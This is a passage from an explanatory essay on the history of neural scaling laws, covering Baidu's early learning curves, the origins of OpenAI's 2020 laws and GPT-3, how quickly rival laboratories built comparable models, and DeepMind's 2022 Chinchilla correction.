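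Neither group had proof that scale was worth the money. Baidu's researchers had projected in 2019 that desirable accuracy in language might require models with tens of billions of parameters, and OpenAI's researchers cite the paper containing those projections. But Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it was still important to check whether a lower loss improves performance on useful language tasks. A laboratory that spent heavily on scale in 2020 had to believe it would be worth the money, which the curves could not establish. The case for a link between the two companies is strongest for this belief, and it depends more on the people involved than on the papers.

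### The researchers who changed employers

Amodei joined Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014 and left at the end of 2015, according to *百度最狠前员工* (roughly, "Baidu's fiercest former employee", 2026), a profile on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). According to the profile, Greg Diamos, who later led the scaling study, spotted code that Amodei had written at Stanford and pressed the team to hire him. Amodei went from Baidu to Google, as 成 reports, and later to OpenAI.

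He therefore left about two years before Baidu published the scaling study. He could have known the speech results when he left, but not the published exponents for language. He may have heard about the later work from former colleagues, though this isn't in the published accounts.

There is good evidence that the speech work influenced Amodei. According to the Huxiu profile, he traces his fascination with scaling to his year with Andrew Ng's team. In *The Essay That Started the AI Race*, the journalist Kevin Roose names the Baidu speech system among the experiments behind an internal essay on scaling that Amodei wrote at OpenAI. Amodei dated that essay to 2017 in his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Together with Diamos's recollection that Amodei understood the finding early, this makes a strong case that Amodei brought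 a belief in scale from Baidu to OpenAI.

That belief had other sources. Roose reports that Amodei reasoned from the animal world, where bigger brains usually go with greater intelligence. OpenAI also had its own experience with larger language models, and Alec Radford, first author of its GPT and GPT-2 papers, helped write the 2020 scaling paper.

Amodei's part in that paper was also smaller than popular accounts suggest. According to its statement of contributions, Kaplan and McCandlish led the research and Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". OpenAI may have wanted scaling laws because of him, but others did most of the work of finding them.

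Heewoo Jun is a more direct link between the two sets of authors, but a later one. The references in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) list him as an author of both Baidu's 2017 study and OpenAI's October 2020 paper on images, video and mathematics. He isn't an author of OpenAI's January 2020 paper and isn't thanked in it, so he can't be shown to have influenced it.

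Kaplan and colleagues proposed in January to test their laws on images, audio and video, before Jun's name had appeared on any of OpenAI's scaling papers. Jun may have helped to carry out that plan, but the October paper's tests in several fields need not reflect a habit he brought from Baidu.

Two more of Baidu's nine authors, Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou, helped write Google's T5 paper in 2019. Their move can't explain OpenAI's laws, but it shows that Google, like OpenAI, had access to people who knew Baidu's methods for measuring learning curves.

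### Did scaling laws begin at Baidu?

In 2026, Chinese media often traced the laws to Baidu. The title of *从CerebrasIPO聊起* (2026), an article on NetEase (网易), links the "germination" of the scaling law with the history of Baidu's American laboratory. 虎嗅网 calls the Deep Speech 2 results an early form of the law and says that the 2020 paper formally named it. 成's longer account of Amodei's time at Baidu doesn't credit the company with discovering the laws.

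The Huxiu profile relies on Deep Speech 2, the weaker of Baidu's two pieces of evidence. According to the profile, accuracy rose along a smooth curve as the team enlarged the model, the data and the computing power together. But Hestness and colleagues, from the same laboratory, say the curve came from a single model size with varying amounts of data. The profile also omits the 2017 study, which used models of increasing size and supports Baidu's case much better.

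It also gives Amodei too much credit. Researchers often refer to the Deep Speech 2 paper by his name because he is listed first, but according to the profile itself, the 34 names are in alphabetical order. His place in the list is therefore not evidence that he drew the curve or suggested drawing it.

Whether Baidu discovered scaling laws first depends on what people mean by a scaling law. *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a news story about the dispute, describes the law as the finding that a model gets stronger as its training data and parameters grow. Baidu did not discover that, as its own researchers acknowledged in 2017.

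Baidu has the best claim to the discovery if a "neural scaling law" means a measured power law for modern neural networks that holds across several fields. Western researchers agree. Villalobos starts the modern study of the subject with the Baidu paper, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) credits Baidu and then OpenAI with laying its foundation. If the term includes a law for compute and a rule for allocating it, which is how laboratories came to use scaling laws, OpenAI published the first full version and Baidu had only parts of it.

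The dispute is also weak evidence about whether China or the United States discovered the laws. The company was Chinese, but the laboratory was in California, and Ng had recruited both Amodei and the laboratory's director, Adam Coates, from Stanford. The laboratory's researchers later took what they had learned to other American laboratories.

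## Was the scaling insight public for years before laboratories acted on it?

The claim that error falls predictably with scale was public for more than two years before laboratories acted on it. Baidu published its learning curves in December 2017, and 29 months passed before OpenAI described GPT-3, the first very large language model that a laboratory had planned with the help of fitted curves, in May 2020. Laboratories mostly did not wait years to act on the separate claim that very large scale is worth paying for. Good public evidence for that claim dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, and within a year Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had all built much larger language models.

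The answer depends on what counts as acting. Under a strict definition, a laboratory acts on the insight when it uses a fitted curve to choose the size of a training run. The training of GPT-3 meets this definition only loosely, since the GPT-3 paper shows no such calculation. Under a broader definition, a laboratory acts when it trains a model with ten times as much compute as its last comparable one, whatever its reasons. The broader definition covers people who believed in scale without having read a scaling paper, so it is the better test of whether laboratories were holding back.

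### What laboratories built from 2018 to early 2020

In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues trace the growth of Transformer language models through six earlier systems.

| First public | Model | Developer | Parameters in the largest version | Growth over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 117 million | |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | about 340 million | 3 times |
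| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | 4.5 times |
| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | 5.4 times |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion | 1.3 times |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | 1.5 times |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 10 times |

Companies other than OpenAI increased the size of the largest model on this list elevenfold in the year between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG. At that pace, a model with 175 billion parameters would have appeared in about February 2021. At the slower pace that followed Megatron-LM, it would have appeared in autumn 2021. GPT-3 therefore came roughly 9 to 16 months early. These models are too few to establish a reliable trend, but they do show that OpenAI sped up a race that several companies had already joined.

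GPT-3 stands out less when the models are compared by training compute. Brown and colleagues estimate that the largest BERT took about 6 petaflop/s-days to train, the largest T5 about 380, and GPT-3 3,640. Google's T5 therefore used about 60 times as much compute as its BERT had a year earlier, while GPT-3 used less than ten times as much as T5. T5 had a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters but trained on about a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3. Under the looser definition, Google had acted with T5, seven months before GPT-3 came out.

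Google's researchers were also studying a version of OpenAI's question about how best to use more compute. The T5 paper compares longer training with larger models, given four times as much compute. Because these experiments tested only one increase in compute, they can't give a curve to extrapolate.

In their 2019 projections, Hestness and colleagues noted that Google researchers had said they would like to train a trillion-parameter model, made of many small networks, on a trillion words. They also wrote that the best recurrent word models of the time already had about a billion parameters, with a large share of them in the table that converts words into numbers. The list of Transformers therefore understates how big models were at the start.

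Google and OpenAI had different uses in mind for a large model. Google designed BERT and T5 so that a developer could train them further for each task, such as answering questions or classifying reviews. A company with that plan needs a model good enough to adapt, and has less reason to pay for one so large that it is expensive to adapt and run. OpenAI was trying to build a model that could do a task from a written prompt without further training, and size seemed to matter more for that.

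### What the published evidence could justify

A developer would have had to extrapolate far beyond the data in Baidu's 2017 paper to justify a model like GPT-3. The word models behind Baidu's cleanest curve trained on at most about 300 million words, or some 430 million tokens. GPT-3 trained on about 700 times as many tokens, a larger gap than the 400-fold range Baidu had measured. The developer would also have had to assume that Transformers followed the same line as recurrent networks.

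A developer who accepted all this would still have known only that, with an exponent of -0.066, 700 times as much data lowers the loss by about 35%. The paper doesn't describe what a model with that lower loss could do. This is a strong defence of the laboratories that did nothing in 2018, because a manager can't easily weigh a reduction in loss against the cost of a year's computing.

The defence gets weaker in February 2019, when Radford, Wu and colleagues published the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They trained four models of different sizes on the same 40 gigabytes of web text and tested them on tasks for which the models had no specific training. The largest beat the best previous results on seven of eight language-modelling data sets. On questions about short passages, it matched or beat three of four comparison systems that had learned from more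 than 127,000 examples. Performance improved steadily with size across tasks, and even the largest model still underfitted its training text, which suggested that more capacity or training would help.

The results on LAMBADA, the last-word test, show how a reader could take this either way.

| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | Gain per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 6.1 points |
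| 762 million | 60.1% | 4.1 points |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 3.1 points |

The ability improved every time the model grew, which gave some reason for optimism. But the gain per doubling fell by half over only a 13-fold increase in size, so a sceptic could reasonably have expected little from the next hundredfold increase. On another test, choosing a missing common noun in a children's book, the two largest models scored almost the same.

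The GPT-2 paper also shows that OpenAI knew of Baidu's work even before its own scaling-laws paper. The GPT-2 paper's related-work section cites the 2017 study and says that similar trends seemed to hold for individual tasks and to continue past a billion parameters. OpenAI's language researchers had therefore publicly connected Baidu's curves with useful abilities 15 months before GPT-3.

Hestness and colleagues also presented their projections in February 2019, so from then on target model sizes were public, although the projected training times looked prohibitive. A reader in the spring of 2019 could have made a case for something like GPT-3, but only by combining Baidu's curves and projected model sizes with OpenAI's test results, and by believing that many processors working together could shorten training enough.

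### Money, hardware and engineering

Money was a small obstacle for the largest companies. The pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3's training run cost about $5 million, and noted that the whole research project cost much more. Google could easily have afforded that, but few university groups could. OpenAI had no parent company like Google to pay for larger runs, so it had to create a for-profit company to raise the money.

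Waiting also made the work cheaper. Gwern cites an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was halving every 16 months as chips and methods improved. On that estimate, a GPT-3 equivalent would have cost about $15 million in December 2017. A laboratory that expected prices to keep falling could believe in scaling and still wait a year or two.

The hardware also existed by 2017. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero that year with an estimated 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute, about half as much as GPT-3 took. The V100 chip went on sale the same year, and 1,000 of them running at a quarter of their peak speed could have done the arithmetic for training GPT-3 in about four months.

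But GPT-3 posed an engineering problem that AlphaGo Zero did not. AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to play games against itself, and many machines can play separate games without communicating much. GPT-3 was a single network too large for any one chip. At two bytes per parameter, its weights fill 350 gigabytes, while the larger version of the V100 had 32 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times more space than the weights alone. Developers had to split each layer or group of layers across chips and keep all the chips busy while they exchanged results.

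Google had software for splitting models in this way by 2018. Nvidia built Megatron-LM largely to show how to split models across its own chips, and Microsoft used Turing-NLG to demonstrate its new training software, so most other developers had good public tools only from late 2019 or early 2020. Engineering is therefore the best practical explanation for why no dense model of GPT-3's size appeared in 2018. But the engineering delay also depended partly on what companies believed, because one convinced in 2017 that it needed such a model could have put its engineers on the problem sooner.

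### The "Big Blob of Compute"

Some people at OpenAI were convinced early. Dario Amodei argued for scale in an internal essay, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". OpenAI never released it, but in October 2026 Roose posted the first 10 of its more than 25 pages online. He describes the rest as mainly technical argument with AI safety researchers.

Amodei thought most AI researchers were too clever and invented complicated solutions to problems that would disappear in a larger system. In a passage that Roose quotes, Amodei compares intelligence to a snowflake, which forms on its own under the right conditions rather than being assembled from bits of ice. For a neural network, those conditions are a training target, compute, parameters, numerical settings that keep training stable, and enough experience.

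In his interview with Patel, Amodei recalled listing seven factors in the essay: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as scale grows, and two concerning numerical stability. He said the essay wasn't about language models in particular, because OpenAI was then also working on robotics and games.

Amodei claimed that a simple system, given enough compute and a rich environment, would develop almost any intelligent behaviour, and he concluded that researchers should stop working on most of the alternatives. Baidu's papers treated each task separately and made no claim this broad. Colleagues who accepted Amodei's argument had a reason to spend money on scale before anyone could show them what results it would produce.

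The essay seems to have contributed much less to the science. Neither Roose nor Amodei mentions a fitted curve, an exponent or a recommended model size when describing it. A rival who obtained a copy would have found a reason to try large models, but apparently no way to choose between 10 billion parameters and 100 billion. OpenAI could not make that choice without the measurements it published in 2020.

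The date of Amodei's essay is slightly uncertain, so it may have come before or after Baidu's curves. Roose places it in 2017, before the first GPT. Amodei also gives the year as 2017, but he told Patel that GPT "had just come out", which happened in June 2018. If his memory of the order is right, he finished the essay about six months after Baidu's paper appeared and could have read that paper first. The advantage of having the idea in private was short-lived in any case, because Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, published a similar argument in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" in March 2019.

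How much the essay changed OpenAI's behaviour is harder to establish. Several early employees told Roose that it convinced them that scale mattered more than they had believed. Roose himself says it led OpenAI to scale up its language models to test the hypothesis. The employees were speaking years after scaling had succeeded, when any early document in its favour would look prophetic. Amodei declined to comment, and Roose was promoting a book that Kirkus Reviews (2026) lists as published on 6 October, the day after his post. The employees' testimony is good evidence that the essay had influence inside the company. The claim that it caused GPT-2 and GPT-3 needs more evidence, because the researchers working on those models could also see that each larger version did better.

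Amodei was less confident than the essay's reputation suggests. He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, he thought of it as "a 50/50 thing", but he also thought everyone else's estimate was far too low. To act, a laboratory only had to think scale was likely enough to work to justify spending a few million dollars.

### Did the rivals lack belief?

Gwern's essay is the best-known contemporary argument that laboratories were slow to act on the scaling insight. He wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind, Google's two AI laboratories, had the hardware, budgets and people to match GPT-3 but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He thought Google Brain was too practical and short-term for such a speculative project. He wrote that DeepMind held what he called the weak scaling hypothesis, which says that researchers must first find the right algorithm for each part of intelligence,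 such as memory or exploration, and can then enlarge each part. He attributed the strong version to OpenAI, which says that one simple design will develop those abilities by itself if it is large enough.

He was right that the knowledge was available. Besides the Baidu and Rosenfeld papers, Gwern's bibliography of scaling research includes a 2018 study of image networks trained on billions of hashtagged Instagram pictures and several papers from 2018 and 2019 on how to enlarge networks or their training batches. These papers seem related partly because of hindsight, since few readers in 2018 would have grouped a paper about Instagram photographs with one about batch sizes.

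His evidence about whether the laboratories believed in scaling is weaker. He inferred their views from what they published and from the contempt for scaling he saw among machine-learning researchers on Twitter, and he offers no account from inside Google or DeepMind. He also pointed out that by 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3, nobody else had announced a dense model larger than Turing-NLG. But a large model takes months to plan, train and describe, and he wondered whether Google was already working on a competitor.

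Saying that a laboratory didn't build the model because it didn't believe in scale is circular if the only evidence of its disbelief is that it didn't build the model. T5 and the stated wish for a trillion parameters suggest that people at Google believed in scale of some kind. They may have doubted the narrower claim that a single dense network trained only to predict text deserved most of the money. Internal budgets and planning documents from 2019 could show whether anyone at Google proposed such a network and why managers refused, but no published source seems to include them.

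Gwern also suggests an explanation based more on incentives. OpenAI had far fewer people and far less money than DeepMind, so it was unlikely to win by DeepMind's method of developing many algorithms in parallel. If scaling failed, OpenAI would be no worse off than if it had never tried. DeepMind had secure funding and a method that was already producing famous results, so it could wait until someone else had tested the idea. Two laboratories with the same estimate of whether scaling would work could therefore reasonably have made different choices.

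Gwern's account of his own surprise may be the most telling evidence in the essay. He followed the scaling papers closely and sympathised with their conclusions, but he had expected GPT-3 to have closer to 100 billion parameters. The results from Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG had made him think that the curves were starting to bend and that it might be hard to justify going past 100 billion. He knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers what GPT-3 could do. If an enthusiast with all the published evidence had these doubts in early 2020, a manager at Google who shared them was not ignoring an established fact.

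Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built. After May 2020, rivals no longer had to extrapolate from small models to learn that a model with 175 billion parameters could be trained and would keep improving. If doubt had been their main obstacle, they should have begun large projects soon after, and any further delay would have come mostly from engineering, hardware and money.

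## How fast did rivals build models on the scale of GPT-3?

DeepMind finished training a model larger than GPT-3 in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. By then, companies in China, South Korea, Israel and the United States had announced models of similar size. Outside researchers could not obtain the weights of a model of GPT-3's size until May 2022.

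*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, is the fullest study of how GPT-3's methods spread. Some of the training dates in the table are his estimates.

| Model | Developer | Country | Parameters | Training tokens | Announced | Months after GPT-3's paper | Training finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and partners | China | 207 billion | unclear: 40 or 409 billion | April 2021 | 11 | unclear |
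| HyperCLOVA | Naver | South Korea | 204 billion | unclear | May 2021 | 12 | unknown |
| Wu Dao 2.0 (sparse, not comparable) | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | China | 1.75 trillion | not comparable | June 2021 | 13 | unknown |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Israel | 178 billion | 300 billion | August 2021 | 15 | about June 2021 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | China | 246 billion | 180 billion | October 2021 | 17 | unknown |
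| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | United States | 530 billion | 270 billion | October 2021 | 17 | unknown |
| Gopher | DeepMind | United Kingdom | 280 billion | 300 billion | December 2021 | 19 | December 2020 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | China | 260 billion | unclear | December 2021 | 19 | unknown |
| PaLM | Google | United States | 540 billion | 780 billion | April 2022 | 23 | unknown |
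| OPT-175B | Meta | United States | 175 billion | 300 billion | May 2022 | 24 | January 2022 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | International, with French public funding | 176 billion | 366 billion | July 2022 | 26 | July 2022 |

(The token counts for Jurassic-1, Megatron-Turing NLG and Gopher are those that Hoffmann and colleagues list. OPT-175B's 300 billion includes repeats, since Meta's collection held about 180 billion tokens.)

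Wu Dao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it was a sparse model, or mixture of experts. Such a model contains many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them. In *Yuan 1.0*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) put the size of a single expert at up to 10 billion parameters. Applying C ≈ 6ND to the total parameter count would therefore greatly overstate the training compute. Wu and colleagues also knew of no sparse model that anyone had tried on new tasks without further training, and the ability to do such tasks was GPT-3's main attraction.

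### Announcing a size, finishing training and matching GPT-3

PanGu-α was the first publicly reported dense model with more parameters than GPT-3, but reaching that size requires only that a developer can spread the model across its chips and start training. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (*PanGu-α*, 2021) trained versions with 2.6 billion, 13 billion and 207 billion parameters on Huawei's own processors. They write that the loss was still falling when training ended and that the models were "still under-trained". They tested the two smaller versions on a wide range of Chinese tasks, but for the largest they report only its loss, perplexity (another measure of how well it predicts text) and samples of its writing.

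It is also unclear how much text the largest version of PanGu-α was trained on. Multiplying the updates, batch sizes and passage length in the published training settings gives about 409 billion tokens. Cottier estimates about 40 billion from the paper's graph of the training loss. The larger number may be a schedule that the team had not completed. In September 2021, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) still described the training of the 207-billion-parameter model as ongoing, though that description may have come from the April paper. PanGu-α used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute if the lower figure is right, and about 1.6 times GPT-3's compute if the higher one is.

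HyperCLOVA is also incompletely documented. Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced a version with 204 billion parameters in May 2021, but Kim and colleagues at the company describe models only up to 82 billion. Estimates of the compute used to train the larger version differ by a factor of ten.

DeepMind trained Gopher long before announcing it. Its paper on the model, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), came out in December 2021, but *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) quotes DeepMind's researchers as writing that they trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020. Cottier estimates that they published about nine months later than they could have, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

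OpenAI had waited too. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before its paper. DeepMind's lag can therefore be any of three lengths:

- 7 months, from OpenAI's publication to the end of Gopher's training
- 14 months, from the end of one training run to the end of the other
- 19 months, from one paper to the other

The 14-month figure is the best measure of the gap between what OpenAI and DeepMind could build, although it depends on a guess about GPT-3. An outsider going by publication dates would have put DeepMind 19 months behind OpenAI, and also behind several companies that had in fact built their models after DeepMind did.

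Cottier is 90% confident that Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3. The Chinese and Korean models are harder to compare with GPT-3 because their developers tested them mostly in languages other than English. Parameter count is a poor substitute for test results. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021), Baidu's paper on its large model, lists scores on a test of sorting news headlines by topic. The full Yuan 1.0 got 57.2% right, and a version with 13 billion parameters got 57.5%. Inspur had trained the smaller model on 300 billion tokens and the larger on only 180 billion. One test with so small a difference proves little about the two models in general, but their parameter counts would have suggested a clear win for the larger one.

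### How many followed the 2020 recipe?

Every dense model in the table below with a known token count was trained on roughly 0.5 to 2 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's 2022 paper recommended about 20. The last column applies OpenAI's 2020 constants to each model's compute, assuming training at the critical batch size.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Parameters under the 2020 law |
|---|---|---|---|
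| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.5 | 530 billion | 650 billion |
| Yuan 1.0 | 0.7 | 246 billion | 280 billion |
| Gopher | 1.1 | 280 billion | 440 billion |
| PaLM | 1.4 | 540 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 175 billion | 310 billion |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 1.7 | 178 billion | 320 billion |
| OPT-175B | 1.7 | 175 billion | 310 billion |
| BLOOM | 2.1 | 176 billion | 360 billion |

PanGu-α would have had 0.2 training tokens per parameter on the lower estimate and 2.0 on the higher. The version of the 82-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA that Naver used in its benchmark tests had 1.8, and the version it offered to users, which trained for longer, had 3.7.

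All of GPT-3's successors in the table followed the general advice to build a very large model and train it on comparatively little text. All eight models were smaller than the formula recommends, and only Yuan 1.0 and Megatron-Turing NLG came close. As in the earlier comparison for GPT-3, the formula's sizes are only a rough guide.

Many developers probably copied GPT-3 instead of calculating from the 2020 scaling law. Jurassic-1, Gopher and OPT-175B all trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3, although Gopher was 60% larger. Kim and colleagues write that they made their design similar to GPT-3's and chose sizes between its 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions. Wu and colleagues cite OpenAI's scaling laws as evidence that larger models do better, but their rules for choosing the number and width of layers are mainly meant to keep thousands of processors busy. PaLM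 departed furthest from GPT-3's design and training. It used eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Under the 2020 law, a model trained with that much compute should have 4.6 times the parameters and 1.7 times the tokens, but Google used 3.1 times the parameters and 2.6 times the tokens.

A recipe that needed little text also suited developers working in languages other than English. Zeng and colleagues judged the existing Chinese collections too small for a model of 200 billion parameters, and filtered nearly 80 terabytes of raw data down to 1.1 terabytes. Inspur started with more than 860 terabytes of web pages and kept 4.2 terabytes. At 20 tokens per parameter, Inspur's model, Yuan 1.0, would have needed 4.9 trillion tokens, 27 times as many as it was trained on.

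### Cottier's case studies

Cottier studied nine language models in detail, including GPT-3. He used public documents and interviews or emails with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it was dense, predicted text in sequence and took at least 10^23 operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. In a wider survey, he found 13 such models up to September 2022.

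Cottier estimated two main lags: another laboratory took 7 months to produce a better model than GPT-3, and it took 23 months for someone to deliberately copy GPT-3 and publish the result. (The table gives 24 for the second because it counts calendar months.) The 23-month figure depends on whether OPT-175B counts as a success. Its accuracy was about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average over 14 tests, just within the limit Rethink Priorities had set. Cottier later wrote that he would probably no longer class it as a successful replication. Researchers also had to apply to Meta for OPT-175B's weights, whereas anyone could download BLOOM's.

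By his account, compute was the main obstacle for most developers, followed by a lack of engineers who knew how to train models of this size. He estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $33 million, so Gwern's estimate of about $5 million is at the bottom of his range. Failed runs and preliminary experiments bring his total to about $49 million.

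| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the fall came from better chips. Nvidia's A100, which Meta used to train OPT-175B, is up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used.

Cottier estimates that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries in an average project, with an interval of 3 to 81 times. That ratio understates the importance of staff, because a company can't quickly hire people with such rare experience. He thinks a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. Skill and money could partly replace each other. With about $2 million for compute, only the best three to seven laboratories could have copied GPT-3, because that budget left almost no room for waste.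 With $10 million, four people with two years of such experience between them might have managed it.

The GPT-3 paper helped rivals by giving the model's training settings. The volunteer research group EleutherAI copied them for GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model announced in February 2022, and Cottier estimates that this saved the group a month. OpenAI did not release its training code, and the lack of any public equivalent delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. Nvidia's public Megatron-LM code later filled much of that gap, and Meta, AI21 Labs, Naver, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on it.

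Cottier judged that publicity mattered more than any of these details. Interest in GPT-3 surged when people began posting examples of its output on Twitter, some time after the paper came out. Searches for GPT-3 made up a larger share of all searches in China than in South Korea or the United States. South Korea's share was about a third of China's, and the United States' about a ninth. This fits the order of the announcements, though developers in China and South Korea had another reason to build their own models, since GPT-3's training text was about 93% English and less than 0.02% Korean.

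Cottier estimates that learning of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He also estimates that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, based on a weighted average of two readings of past trends and one researcher's offhand remark. The growth in model sizes suggests a similar figure of 9 to 16 months. His sample is small and covers only language models, and he warns that many of his estimates could be wrong by a large factor.

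### Ideas, chips and staff

Developers lagged behind OpenAI for different reasons. EleutherAI was founded to copy GPT-3, had capable engineers and knew how OpenAI had built the model, but it did not get past 20 billion parameters. It had no money for compute and relied on processors that the cloud company CoreWeave lent it for free. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, first told Cottier that with more processors the group could probably have copied GPT-3, and later put the chance at 40 to 50%.

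Naver used 1,024 A100s to train the 82-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA on 150 billion tokens in 13.4 days. At that rate, the same chips could have done the computation needed to train GPT-3 in about 57 days. A company with such a cluster could announce a model within a year of deciding to build one, if it could also find the engineers and the training text.

Cottier, like Gwern, attributes the delay at Google and DeepMind to what the companies believed. He thinks neither had grasped how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably it would improve with scale. The evidence from DeepMind only partly supports this. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that his colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind was therefore already working on this before the seven months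 began, and a company starting from nothing in May 2020 could not have expected to match its pace. Google did not publish PaLM until April 2022, but it had trained a dense model of 137 billion parameters by September 2021, so it had not ignored scale.

Baidu's delay is the hardest to explain by lack of access to the idea, because its own researchers had published the learning curves in December 2017, exactly four years before it announced ERNIE 3.0 Titan. As late as July 2021, its leading language model was *ERNIE 3.0* (2021), which had 10 billion parameters and trained on 375 billion tokens with 384 V100s. By the usual formula, that took about a fourteenth of GPT-3's compute. For Titan, Baidu got computing support from Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-sponsored institute that had also helped to build PanGu-α. A shortage of chips may therefore have held Baidu back in 2021, but it can't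 explain the whole four years at a company of Baidu's size.

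## How did DeepMind correct the law in 2022?

By early 2022, most of the largest dense language models had trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. That March, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that these models were far too large for the compute used to train them. They advised increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used about the same compute.

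### More than 400 training runs

DeepMind trained more than 400 Transformers on MassiveText, the collection of web pages, books, news and code behind Gopher. The models had from about 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many of OpenAI's 2020 models had fewer than 100 million. Every run ended before a full pass through the text, so the models saw almost nothing twice, and the team could use the training loss to measure how well a model predicted new text.

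The team also matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. The learning rate fell tenfold along a cosine curve and reached its lowest value near the end of training. The researchers also tested schedules meant for up to five times as many steps, and found that the final loss was clearly worse when a schedule was more than 25% too long.

A model's loss 20 billion tokens into a training run planned for 130 billion is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned for 20 billion, because the learning rate is still high. Developers therefore can't use the mid-run loss to judge how good a model trained on only 20 billion tokens would be. OpenAI had relied on such mid-run losses, which DeepMind gave as one reason the two groups' results differed.

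### Three ways to find the best model size

In the first method, the team fixed the model size and varied the number of tokens. It trained models ranging from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. The researchers smoothed the loss curves so they could read off the loss of every run at any amount of compute. At 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and the number of tokens it had processed. The best model size and number of tokens both grew as C^0.50. All the lowest-loss points came from the last 15% of their runs, which supports DeepMind's decision to match the schedule to the run.

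In the second method, the team set nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and trained models of many sizes with each. With the largest budget, a model with 1 billion parameters can train on 500 billion tokens, but one with 16 billion can train on only about 31 billion. On a graph of final loss against model size, the results for each budget formed a valley. Models to the left of the lowest point were too small, and those to the right had trained on too little text.

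DeepMind fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget. Across the nine budgets, the best size grew as C^0.49 and the number of tokens as C^0.51. This is the most direct of the three methods, because it uses only final losses and needs no assumption about how the loss depends on size and data. DeepMind also applied it separately to two parts of MassiveText, where the exponents for model size were 0.50 on C4, a collection of web text, and 0.53 on code from GitHub.

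For the third method, the researchers fitted a formula to the final losses from the first two:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They based this form on a standard way of breaking down a learner's error. They interpret the data term as also covering the error from stopping after a limited number of training steps. DeepMind's paper cites neither Baidu's paper nor the one by Rosenfeld and colleagues, whose formula has the same form. The third method gave exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for tokens.

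| Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for tokens | Growth of model with 100 times the compute | Growth of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sizes, varied tokens | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Fixed compute, varied sizes | 0.49 | 0.51 | 9.5 times | 10.5 times |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 8.3 times | 12 times |
| OpenAI's rule of 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 29 times | 3.5 times |

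The three methods aren't fully independent, since the third uses runs from the other two and all three share one training setup. Still, DeepMind's range for the second method's exponent is 0.46 to 0.53, far below OpenAI's 0.73.

DeepMind also compared the two rules on a small scale. For a budget of 10^21 operations, OpenAI's rule gave an optimal model size of 4.68 billion parameters, and DeepMind's first method gave 2.86 billion. The team trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, the smaller model was trained on about 60 billion tokens and the larger one on about 35 billion.

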